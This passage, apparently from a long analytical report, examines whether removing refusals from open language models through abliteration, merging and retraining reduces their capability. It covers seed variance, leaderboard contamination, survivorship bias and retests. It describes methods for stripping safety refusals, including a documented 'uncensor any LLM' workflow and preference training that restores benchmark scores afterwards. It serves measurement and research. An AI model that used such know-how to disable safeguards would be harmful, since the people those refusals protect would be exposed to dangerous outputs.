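A search depends on random numbers, which are determined by a number called the *seed*. Young repeated all ten searches on the two smallest models with a second seed. The share of held-out harmful prompts that the winning version refused changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. With one method, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one under the first seed, but the difference was zero under the second.

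These changes are much larger than the sampling error. With 972 prompts and a refusal rate of 30 per cent, the standard error is about 1.5 points, whereas Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs of the same search. That estimate falls to 7.2 points without three of the repeated searches, which also differed in a technical setting. More test prompts would not reduce this variation, because the two seeds produced models that behave differently.

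Luck in the search, unlike luck with the test prompts, carries over to new prompts, so a version from a lucky search will go on refusing less. Someone who runs five searches and publishes the best result therefore publishes a model with a real advantage, but its refusal rate is a poor guide to what one search normally achieves. Extra searches take little time. On a single data-centre processor, a search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes with most methods and 81 minutes with the slowest.

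Young ran only one seed for each of the 32 searches on the larger models, so this effect is only assumed to be the same size there as on the small ones. Winners that change with the seed are a familiar problem elsewhere in machine learning. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared rules for choosing how to train a model, and repeated the training with five seeds wherever a new rule disagreed with the baseline. In 10 of 12 such cases for one rule and 11 of 14 for another, the new rule's choice beat the baseline's with some seeds and lost to it with others. The paper adds that repeatedly revising a rule on the same benchmarks yields no independent evidence that it works.

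### Do refusal counts hold up on new prompts?

In Young's data, the 42 survivors refused an average of 43 of the 100 prompts used for the search, but only about 32 per cent of the harmful held-out prompts. If selection had inflated the search results, the survivors should have refused the held-out prompts more often than the search prompts.

This does not rule out harm from selection, because the two sets of prompts are not equally likely to be refused. The unedited originals refused between 93 and 100 of the search prompts, but only 56 to 90 per cent of the held-out ones. As a share of their originals' refusals, the selected versions' refusals were about 44 per cent on the search prompts and 40 per cent on the held-out ones. This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because an edit may work better on some kinds of request, and that difference could hide a selection effect of several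 percentage points. A direct test would need fresh prompts from the same collection as the search prompts, with refusals counted the same way. If refusals rose on the fresh prompts for the selected versions but not for versions picked at random, selection would be the likely cause.

Young rescored the exported models on the original 100 prompts, and 37 of 46 came within two refusals of their earlier count. This confirms that most exports matched the version in the search, but rerunning the same prompts can't show whether the earlier count was due to luck.

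Across the 42 survivors, the rank correlation between search-set and held-out refusal was 0.77, so models that did well in the search generally did well on held-out prompts. But these models ranged from 4 refusals to 98, and any prompts can detect differences that large. Choosing among close competitors is harder. In 12 comparisons of the methods on a single model, the method with the fewest refusals in the search was also the best on held-out prompts only seven times. In the four larger pairs, newer releases also appeared to resist one method much better on the search prompts, with an average of 20.3 more refusals per hundred, but the average difference on held-out prompts was about 1.3 points.

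Some of this disagreement may come from the way each set was scored. During the search, the tool counted stock refusal phrases, which could favour versions that avoid the phrases without becoming more compliant. On held-out prompts, Young relied mainly on WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals. When Young applied both methods to the same held-out answers, counting phrases gave a refusal rate only half a point higher on average, so there was no general sign that models were refusing without the stock phrases. For individual models, however, the two methods differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. Nobody checked a sample of the answers by hand, so it is unclear which method was right. This uncertainty affects all of Young's refusal rates, but not the benchmark scores, which don't depend on WildGuard.

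### What do makers disclose about the versions they discard?

No published survey seems to have counted how many model cards report discarded versions. When the tool that Young used runs one of its built-in methods, the upload includes a full record of the search, with the settings and scores of every trial. It shows how many versions were tried and how close the next-best ones scored to the one chosen. Young's uploads contain this record for three of the five methods. The other two methods needed a modified copy of the tool, and their uploads omit it.

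Even a complete record covers only one search. A maker who ran five searches and uploaded the best model would normally publish one record, which wouldn't include the other four. The search also scores only refusals and divergence, so a reader can't tell from its record whether the maker later used a benchmark to choose among the finished models.

Young's results differ from those on a published model card, which reported no refusals on the 100 search prompts after a search of 60 trials. Young ran the same method with the same default settings twice on the same original model, with 100 trials each time, and the selected versions refused 59 and 63 of the prompts. The card's author may have run several searches and reported the best, but there are other possible explanations. For example, one user of the tool reported that the same settings gave 52 refusals on one machine and 11 on another.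 Young did not rerun the version that the card describes, so the cause remains unknown.

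## How did leaderboards and leaked test questions shape what was released?

The removal tools described so far don't use benchmark scores, but the people who publish models often care about them a great deal. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ranked open models on a public site called the Open LLM Leaderboard. A high rank attracted users to a model and led other makers to build their own models from it. Some of the top models had been trained on test questions, and the models built from them could inherit the answers.

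### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the leaderboard after its researchers tried to compare several published models and couldn't reproduce the reported scores. Developers had released scores without the code behind them, and most had used prompts or settings that favoured their own models, according to Hugging Face's June 2024 announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

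Hugging Face ran the tests itself, so makers got free, comparable scores for whatever they submitted. It scored more than 7,500 models in the first year or so, and noted that users sometimes submitted many variants at once. A maker could then promote the highest-ranked variant, which is how a winner's curse arises. Rank also mattered to hobbyists. When the leaderboard closed, Quazim0t0, who had once reached 112th place, wrote that it had provided "a lot of incentive" to make better models.

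In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks on its leaderboard. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA had turned up in some fine-tuning datasets. The harder replacements included MMLU-Pro, IFEval and the most difficult competition problems from a collection called MATH. Some models that had scored well on GSM8K scored almost zero on MATH. That pattern is weak evidence of memorisation by itself, because a model that could do grade-school arithmetic and nothing harder would also produce it.

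The announcement also said that the old GSM8K test cut off a model's answer at the first colon. Wordy models lost points for this, and some scored zero despite doing well on the harder problems. An edit that made a model more or less wordy could therefore have changed its GSM8K score without affecting its arithmetic.

In one of the new results, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its base model scored 19.67. Guessing scores zero. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. As with OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3, the loss can't be attributed to safety training alone, though it looks like evidence of an alignment tax.

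In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialised leaderboards. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

Its successor, Community Evals, launched on 5 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a benchmark's page can host a leaderboard, which automatically collects the scores stored with each model. Users can submit results from tests they ran themselves. Badges distinguish verified results from community-provided ones, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*. The site keeps a history of every change to a submitted score, which makes reporting more transparent, but it has no record of tests whose results nobody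 submitted. A maker who tests ten versions privately and reports one therefore leaves less evidence than one who submitted all ten to the old leaderboard.

### Merging as a search

Free software makes merging easy. A maker can take two models from the top of a leaderboard, combine them in several proportions, have the results scored and keep the best. If the new model ranks highly, other makers will use it in their own merges. This works like selective breeding for high benchmark scores, even if nobody plans it.

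A contributor to the leaderboard discussion *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard* wrote that some model makers "just pick the top scoring models on the leaderboard, then do some merging". In another discussion, a user complained of "mergers of mergers" that combined eight or more models. By 2024, Hugging Face had seen highly ranked models produced by more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

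Repeatedly merging the top-scoring models can produce better ones, but it can also accumulate luck, because the benchmark questions are the same in every round and a merge answers many of them as its parents did. Suppose that all the models are equally able, and that each merge starts with the average luck of its two parents and adds some of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of four merges will then be about 0.4 points luckier than its parents, since M(4) is 1.03. If makers merge these winners with one another and again keep the best of four, the next winner's score will be about 0.8 points too high. After five rounds, it will be about 2 points too high. Each maker will have tested 20 merges by then, but testing all 20 in a single round would have overstated the winner's score by only 0.75 points.

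In real merges, the merged model's luck won't be such a neat average of its parents' luck, and nobody seems to have measured how much carries over. Luck accumulated over the rounds of Hu and Tang's experiments, but it should have accumulated more slowly on the leaderboard, because its benchmarks had far more questions than their question sets.

Hugging Face eventually hid merges from the leaderboard's default view, and some makers resented it. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that users would think badly of merges because the same setting hid contaminated and deleted models. The filter relied on makers to label their merges, and not all did. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a maker complained about unlabelled merges among the top 50 models on the second version of the leaderboard,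 and staff offered to flag any that users reported. A researcher who excluded merges by their labels would therefore still have included some.

### How test answers passed from model to model

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is often accidental, because makers of fine-tuning datasets copy many thousands of examples from one another. In late 2023, users noticed that two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contained questions from TruthfulQA. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, one user listed ten models from the leaderboard's top 20 that seemed to derive from these datasets. Two of them turned out to derive from a cleaned version. A staff member then ran a contamination test and concluded that the listed models had been trained on TruthfulQA data.

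One line of descent in that list began when a maker trained LeoScorpius on Nectar. Another maker used LeoScorpius in a merge called trinity-v1, a third built go-bruins on trinity-v1, and a fourth included go-bruins in GreenNodeLM. The last maker could have inspected every example in their own training data without finding a TruthfulQA question, because the answers came from the weights of go-bruins.

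Often nobody could prove where contamination began. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj traced many high-ranking merges to Marcoroni-7B-v3, a model suspected of having trained on GSM8K. Its page had disappeared from Hugging Face by then, and staff did not usually flag deleted models. In a discussion thread, other users traced its descendants through three further models to two popular ones by Maxime Labonne, who made many models and wrote tutorials on merging. Labonne replied, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models", and agreed that all of them should be flagged. The models' descent from Marcoroni was clear, but nobody in the thread established what Marcoroni's training data contained.

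One of those models, NeuralBeagle14-7B, also appears in MichaelKarpe's *Garrulus and Turdus based models*. MichaelKarpe reported that every model of its size with a higher average score appeared to be contaminated. Most were merges that included Turdus or Garrulus, and the maker of Turdus had described it as "a less contaminated version". Staff flagged the models on the list. NeuralBeagle14-7B ranked just below them, and it was contaminated too if the users who traced it to Marcoroni were also right.

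Some people disputed that the high scores were false. One maker argued in the Marcoroni discussion that leaked arithmetic problems couldn't explain gains of two points on ARC, and Labonne thought the merges performed better than uncontaminated models. Several users preferred the merges for conversation and humour. This is all compatible with contamination, since a model can improve in some respects and also have learned some of the test answers. Chance could also explain some of the ARC gains, because makers who selected merges by their average score favoured those that happened to score well on ARC.

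Staff struggled to settle such disputes. Their test compared each model with a reference model, so it worked best when the tester knew the model's ancestry, but Hugging Face had no good way to make people declare it. Testing every model would have taken a lot of computing, because the leaderboard had not stored the word probabilities that the test used. Staff checked reported models individually, and later told TNTOutburst, in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, that they had put contamination discussions on hold while they finished other software. A model without a flag could therefore still have been trained on test questions.

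### How contamination differs from luck

Contamination adds a third part to a model's score:

score = ability + luck + leak.

The leak is smaller than the share of questions that the model has memorised, because the model would have answered some of them correctly anyway. If it has memorised a share c of the questions and would otherwise get a share p of them right, then

leak = c(1 − p).

Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 60 per cent and has memorised the answers to 20 per cent of the questions. It will score 68 per cent on average. Model B has a true accuracy of 64 per cent and has memorised no answers, so it will score 64 per cent and rank below A. If a merge of the two has a true accuracy of 65 per cent and retains half of A's memorised answers, it will score 68.5 per cent and rank first. The merge is 1 point better than B but appears 4.5 points better. A maker who tries several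 merges will also tend to keep those that retain more of the answers, because they score higher.

Like luck, leaked test questions inflate a model's score again when someone reruns the same benchmark, and new questions remove most or all of the inflation. Choosing among versions on one half of GSM8K and reporting the winner's score on the other half avoids the winner's curse but probably not the effect of a leak, because a dataset that contains GSM8K's test questions is likely to contain some from each half. A longer benchmark doesn't reduce that effect either, unless a smaller share of it has leaked.

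Leaked test questions also raise scores without any selection, as when a maker trains only one version and would have published it whatever the result.

For the comparison between a derivative and its original, what matters is the difference between their leaks:

D − O = difference in ability + difference in luck + (leak in D − leak in O).

The original model may also have been trained on leaked test questions, since developers train on vast amounts of text from the internet. If the derivative retains the memorized answers equally well, and would otherwise score the same as the original on those questions, the leak raises both scores equally and doesn't change the difference between them. This is reasonable to assume for a lightly abliterated model, because abliteration doesn't train the model on any answers. A heavy edit, however, might disrupt the memorized answers and make the loss of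 ability look larger than it is.

Retrained or merged derivatives are more of a problem, because the extra data or the other parent model can add test answers that the original lacked. The derivative's score then rises for a reason unrelated to refusals, which makes safety training appear to have reduced capability more than it did. This is a particular concern with TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues' edit lowered scores on that test, and a maker who repaired such a model with data containing TruthfulQA questions could hide the loss.

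### An uncensored model built from a leaderboard winner

Labonne's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* is an uncensored model whose development is unusually well documented publicly. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), Labonne describes starting from Daredevil-8B, a merge based on Llama 3, because it had the highest MMLU score of any model of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Abliteration lowered its scores on every benchmark Labonne ran. Labonne reports then recovering most of the loss through *preference training*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable.

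The model cards for mlabonne's *Daredevil-8B-abliterated* and *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* give scores for each stage on four groups of tests, including AGIEval (questions from human exams), GPT4All (several tests of common sense and reading) and Bigbench (various kinds of reasoning).

| Model | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 | 51.34 |
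| Daredevil-8B (merge) | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 | 55.87 |
| After abliteration | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 | 55.06 |
| After preference training | 43.73 | 73.60 | 59.36 | 46.80 | 55.87 |

The figures support Labonne's account. Abliteration lowered the average score by 0.81 points, and preference training returned it to exactly its original value. The recovery was uneven, and AGIEval remained 0.4 points below the merge. Labonne also found no improvement on GSM8K, which isn't in the table, and suggested that the training data needed more mathematics. The cards give no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

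Labonne recommended the final model as "an improved version of Llama 3 8B Instruct" for people who don't need censorship. It scored 55.87 and Meta's model scored 51.34, but the merge was already 4.5 points ahead of Meta's model before Labonne removed its refusals. Removing refusals and retraining had opposite effects of equal size, so the uncensored model gained nothing over the merge. Someone who concluded from the two scores that safety training had lowered the score of Meta's model by 4.5 points would be attributing the effect of the merge to the absence of safety training.

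It is harder to say how much of the merge's lead was real. Labonne chose Daredevil-8B for its rank on MMLU, which isn't among the tests in the table, so luck on MMLU can't have raised those scores. The merge also gained 2.9 points on AGIEval and 4.1 on Bigbench, neither of which the leaderboard used at the time. These gains suggest that much of the improvement was real. The largest gain, 7.4 points, was on TruthfulQA, whose questions had leaked into popular datasets. The leak is a reason to check for contamination, but it isn't evidence of it. Labonne reports no such check of the merge or the preference data in the article or model cards.

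A second comparison on the Daredevil-8B-abliterated card uses Meta's own model instead of the merge. Meta's model averaged 51.34. An abliterated copy by another maker averaged 51.21, which gives a naive estimate of −0.1. A version of Meta's model with both abliteration and Labonne's preference training averaged 52.26, which gives +0.9, and TruthfulQA accounts for about 70 per cent of that gain. Meta's model never received the additional training, so the gain does not measure how much safety training had lowered its scores. Isolating the effect of removing refusals would require giving the unedited model the same preference training.

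Labonne's post *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* promoted the final model as having the highest MMLU score in its size class. The card for the version before retraining had presented that version as second best on MMLU. MMLU was one of six scores on the leaderboard, and a maker who can choose which of the six to advertise has another chance to pick a lucky result.

There is little direct evidence about uncensored derivatives beyond this case, in which a maker chose a leaderboard winner, removed its refusals, retrained it and advertised its rank. No published test seems to have shown that an uncensored derivative had memorised benchmark answers, and none of the discussions of contaminated merges described the models as uncensored. That uncensored derivatives were also contaminated is a plausible inference, because their makers use the same datasets and merging software and often start from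 the same popular models.

### Tests with new questions

The most direct way to detect a leak is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems matched to the originals in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned the text of the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. Even the affected models still solved many of the new problems, so memorisation explained only part of their scores.

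Most of those models were developers' own releases, so later work is more informative about what happens when someone retrains a contaminated model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in a public set of 500 competition questions. The model completed the rest word for word more than half the time, but could not do so for problems published after its release. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that training Qwen models with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answers, improved their scores on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards reliably improved scores. They concluded that contamination made the earlier gains unreliable.

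This complicates the idea that a leak does not bias the comparison when the original and the derivative have both seen the same test questions. Further training may make one of them better at recalling the answers, so a retrained uncensored derivative could gain points even if its maker's dataset contained no test questions. Wu and colleagues did not test uncensored models, so it is unknown how often this happens to them.

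New questions also don't remove every advantage of preparing for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines models trained on material that resembles a benchmark but doesn't include its questions. Newer models outperformed older ones on MMLU and GSM8K for the same amount of pretraining computation, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers gave all the models the same practice. A model that has practised multiple-choice questions will do better on new ones too. If a maker adds such practice while removing refusals, a fresh benchmark will show a real improvement at the task, but it will come from the practice rather than from removing refusals.

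### A leaderboard for uncensored models

Makers of uncensored models also have their own leaderboard, UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence). It scores models on how much sensitive or controversial information they know and are willing to give. The score is useful to people who want such information, but because it combines knowledge with willingness, it can't be used to measure how much safety training reduced a model's ability.

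Suppose the score were the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. An original model that can answer 60 per cent correctly, but refuses half of all questions regardless of whether it can answer them, would score 30. An uncensored derivative that can answer only 58 per cent but refuses nothing would score 58, almost twice as much, even though it can answer slightly fewer questions. UGI's actual scoring is more elaborate, but any measure that gives no credit for a refusal will favour uncensored derivatives in the same way.

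UGI is better protected against leaked questions than the Open LLM Leaderboard was, because its maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, writes original questions for it. *Model Testing Paused During Update Transition* describes a halt to all new tests so that DontPlanToEnd could write enough questions to double or triple the set and then retest models on it.

A maker who picks versions by UGI score will favour those that refuse less and answer questions about sensitive subjects more accurately. Nobody seems to have measured whether these versions are also better at arithmetic or programming, so a high UGI score is weak evidence about performance on ordinary benchmarks.

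## Which published models are noticed, kept online and studied?

Most uncensored derivatives never appear in a study. Some stay on their makers' computers, some disappear from Hugging Face, and many remain there with hardly any downloads. Researchers usually test a few popular ones that are still available. If those few have lost less ability than the rest, their average loss will understate the loss across all derivatives, even when every test is accurate. Statisticians call this error *survivorship bias*.

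Mutual funds are the usual example. Suppose that 100 funds open in the same year. Ten years later, 60 are still open and have returned an average of 7 per cent a year, while the 40 that closed had returned an average of 2 per cent. The average for all 100 is 5 per cent, but an investor who looks up the funds on sale today will find an average of 7 per cent, even though each fund's return is reported correctly. Retesting the survivors on new benchmark questions can correct a lucky score but not this error, because it adds no data on the missing cases.

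### How dropouts change an average

The size of the error depends on how closely a model's chance of ending up in a study goes along with its ability:

average of studied models − average of all models = covariance of ability and chance / average chance.

The covariance is positive if more capable models are more likely to be tested, and zero if capability makes no difference. Suppose half of all derivatives score the same as their originals and half score 2 points lower, so that the average loss is 1 point. If researchers are twice as likely to test a derivative with no loss, two thirds of the models they test will have no loss, and the average loss will appear to be 0.67 points. This result depends only on the ratio between the two chances of being tested, and is the same whether they are 60 and 30 per cent or 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, so a small sample isn't biased merely because it is small.

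Preferences for undamaged models multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose an undamaged derivative is 1.5 times as likely as a damaged one to be published, to attract users once published, and to be studied once it has users. It is then about 3.4 times as likely to end up in a study, and the average loss will appear to be 0.46 points, less than half its true size. Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for uncensored models, but there is some evidence about each stage.

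### How many uncensored models are there?

Four attempts to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face gave very different totals. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that used the links between models and the datasets behind them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* used keyword searches. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) gives the number of abliterated models that Hugging Face lists.

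| Source | Data up to | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any language model without safeguards, even if it never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that matched keywords, including compressed copies |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | 12,360 | Derivatives, compressed copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
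| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only (about 600 in 2024) |

Differences in definition explain much of the disagreement. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, is the most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads. It had no safeguards to remove, so it provides no evidence about the effect of removing them. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which may also match models that still refuse harmful requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* starts in 2024, so it omits the models that Hartford and others released in 2023. A language model sorted the paper's search results and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant, but nobody checked its sorting by hand.

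Much of the rest consists of compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely so that it can run on a home computer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 8,164 of these copies and 3,471 new derivatives. The figure of over 6,000 abliterated models probably includes copies too, since it exceeds the other count's total for new derivatives of every kind as of March.

For estimating the alignment tax, 3,471 is the most relevant total, because a copy isn't a new attempt to remove refusals. Including copies can also skew a sample towards one account's work. An account called huihui-ai made 192 of the derivatives, or about 6 per cent, and other accounts published roughly 1,800 compressed copies of them. In a random sample of derivatives and copies, about 17 per cent would come from huihui-ai's edits.

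### Private, deleted and copied models

Outsiders can't search private repositories, and no published count of them seems to exist. Deletions are easier to track. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 language-model repositories, about 0.2 per cent, became inaccessible during the study. Even if every missing model had scored 20 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the average by about 0.04 points.

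This figure covers language models in general, and makers of uncensored ones may delete more of theirs. It also excludes any model that its maker deleted before the study began. A maker who finds on the first day that a derivative produces gibberish may well delete it before any researcher lists it.

Uncensored models can also vanish in large batches. One account had published 936 compressed copies, 11 per cent of all those in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, but it disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. Losing a whole account removes both good and bad models, so it needn't change the average much. Deleting individual models is more likely to change it. If makers delete derivatives that perform badly, the average of the remaining models will be too high. If they delete models that users have accused of contamination, as may have happened with Marcoroni,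 some inflated scores will disappear and the average will be more accurate.

A derivative can remain available after its maker deletes it if other accounts have copied it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per derivative, with about nine for each of Huihui-ai's and about two for each of everyone else's. Most of the people who make copies don't make derivatives. The busiest copying account takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users, while the account that disappeared chose models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". A derivative that nobody requests is therefore more likely to disappear completely when its maker deletes it.

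Compression can reduce a model's accuracy, so researchers who compare a compressed surviving copy with the uncompressed original would measure the damage from compression together with the damage from the edit. They can largely avoid this by using an original compressed in the same way.

### Do people download the best models?

A few accounts dominate what people download. Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts that hosted uncensored models. Five of them received 60.6 per cent of the tracked downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8 per cent while hosting 54 per cent of the repositories. (Sokhansanj's abstract attributes the 60 per cent to the top 5 *per cent* of accounts, which would be about 65 of them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* repeats this and also changes it from a share of downloads to a share of models. The detailed results support five accounts and downloads.)

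Downloads are similarly concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted at most one download per user per day. They found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had been downloaded at least 200 times, and that these models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

Downloads may be this concentrated because users have found the best models, or because they mostly choose familiar names. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tried to distinguish these explanations by testing over 2,000 models from four families. For each family, they selected the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random others, and did the same for adapters, which are small files that modify a model. Many of these failed to download or run. They tested the rest on 2,500 questions drawn from MMLU,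 GSM8K and three other benchmarks.

| Family | Models tested | Average score | Best official release | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

In every family, some little-used model scored higher than the official releases, which most people download. Kahana and colleagues conclude that users have not found the best models. That is convincing for Mistral, where the gap is 14 points. The gap of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B could easily be luck, because the same questions were used to pick the best of 650 models and to score it. One Llama model reached 96.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 83.2 for the official release. That gain is too large to be luck, but it could come from test questions leaking into the training data.

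The average scores are more relevant to survivorship. The typical fine-tune or adapter scored between 11 and 18 points below the best official release, even though the selection favoured popular ones. People evidently publish many models that are worse than the ones they started from, which makes it hard to believe that makers generally withhold bad results. The figures don't show how much ability uncensored derivatives lose, because the sample included fine-tunes of every kind, and many fine-tunes serve narrow purposes.

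Good documentation may attract more users than good performance does. Over 90 per cent of the high-scoring models that Kahana and colleagues found did not document the relevant strength. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The clearest differences were in the model cards, which were longer for popular models and had more code examples and links to papers. The popularity may have come first, though, since someone whose model is already popular has more reason to write a long card.

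Model cards can also mislead the users they attract. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text and found that the popular ones did not consistently do better, and that about 88 per cent of authors had overstated their models' performance. If users choose by advertised scores, they will favour models with lucky or contaminated results as well as better models. Popularity could then be related to published scores but almost unrelated to ability. A comparison that copies scores from popular models' cards would be more biased than one that retests the same models on new questions.

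### How researchers choose which models to test

Large studies often exclude unpopular models at the start. *PTMPicker* (2025), which describes a tool for finding models, began with 253,561 models that had a model card. Of these, 87,022 had not been downloaded in the previous month. The researchers kept only the 5,069 models (2 per cent) with at least 2,000 monthly downloads. *Learning From the Best* excluded, among others, models with fewer than two likes and models less than 180 days old, so its comparison of popular and unpopular models leaves out the least popular. Such limits make sense for helping users find a well-maintained model, but in a study of the alignment tax they would exclude most of the derivatives that people had tried to make.

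Sokhansanj tested 20 uncensored models and called them representative. Sokhansanj first removed models that could not run locally, then ranked the rest within each model family by number of parameters, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and kept the top one. The selection did not depend on downloads or benchmark scores, which is an advantage, but it favoured large and recent models. Limiting each family to one model also gave a rarely modified family as much weight as Llama, which accounted for about half of the repositories. Equal weighting helps in checking whether refusals disappear across many families, which was Sokhansanj's question. The sample would not give the average loss of ability, because small or old models may respond differently to an edit.

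By contrast, the forum post *what does abliteration actually cost* examines a single popular derivative. Its author chose huihui-ai because the account had around 7,000 followers, then picked one of its most downloaded models, an edited Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. The author chose not to make a new edit because they wanted to learn what people lose with a model they already use. Popularity is the right criterion for that purpose, and one widely used model may matter more than a hundred that nobody runs. But the result describes a model that had already succeeded with users, so it can't represent the average attempt.

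A practitioner who publishes as Abliterlitics also chose models by popularity, along with recency, for two comparisons, *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* and *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, the latter covering twelve variants. The two criteria partly offset each other, because popular models have already attracted users, whereas recent ones have had little time to attract users or to disappear. A collection that includes both kinds will probably contain more failures than one based on downloads alone. However, Abliterlitics doesn't state in either comparison how much weight each criterion had, so a reader can't correct for the choice.

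Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, instead used edited models from a single maker, huihui-ai. To test whether abliteration changes how models make decisions, Fafuła compared two original models with their edited versions on predictions about shares on the Warsaw stock exchange. Differences between makers therefore can't explain why one model changed more than the other. But if huihui-ai tested several versions of each model and published the best, both comparisons would be biased in the same direction, and adding more of its models would not remove the bias.

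Random selection avoids these problems, at least among models that are still online. Lin and colleagues came close to it when they checked their classifier. They randomly drew twelve uncensored models for each of four ways of making them, then added the models those were made from. This overrepresents rare methods compared with Hugging Face, but a researcher who knows how common each method is can adjust for that. Lin and colleagues used the sample to measure responses to harmful requests, not ability. A similar sample for benchmark tests would include many obscure models, since only about 8 per cent of the models on their list had more than 10,000 downloads.

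### The case that selection is weak

Survivorship bias would require makers of uncensored models to hold back or remove their failures, and they probably do little of this. Uploading a model costs almost nothing, and automated tools have made it easy to produce one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that makers published about 89 new derivatives a month before one such tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. One account covered 72 model families in 79 days, a pace that leaves little time to compare several finished versions on benchmarks.

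Some makers are also frank about quality. In the model card for *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, Huihui-ai describes the edit as a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and tells users to try a newer version, but the old version stayed online. If all makers did this, the published derivatives would be a nearly complete record of what they had made, and averaging over them would involve little selection.

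In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 22 prolific accounts made only 31 per cent of the new derivatives. The 61 per cent of makers who published just one model account for about a fifth of the total, and each of these models could be its maker's only attempt or the best of twenty. Selection may also affect models published in bulk, because an automated tool may have discarded many versions of each one before its user saw the result.

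The argument is also limited to the decision to publish. In its model card, huihui-ai directs people to the newer version, and this affects which of the two they download, even though both remain available. The forum post covers one of the account's most downloaded models, out of well over a hundred. So even if huihui-ai published everything it made, the post's result would still reflect which models people preferred to download.

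## What do independent retests of published models find?

Independent tests suggest that many published uncensored derivatives score within a point or two of their originals on most benchmarks, while a few score far lower. But abliterated models regularly lose several points on TruthfulQA. In these tests, someone other than the derivative's maker scores both models under the same conditions, so a lucky or mistaken score on a model card can't affect the result. There are only a few such tests, and their results vary so much between derivatives and benchmarks that a reader could cite them to support very different conclusions.

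### Twelve versions of one model

In August 2026, Abliterlitics tested twelve derivatives of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that reasons at length before it answers. It chose them for popularity and recency. Ten were full abliterations and two were small adapters. The report is a practitioner's work and not peer-reviewed, but it gives every variant's scores. The table summarises the changes for the ten abliterations, in percentage points. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

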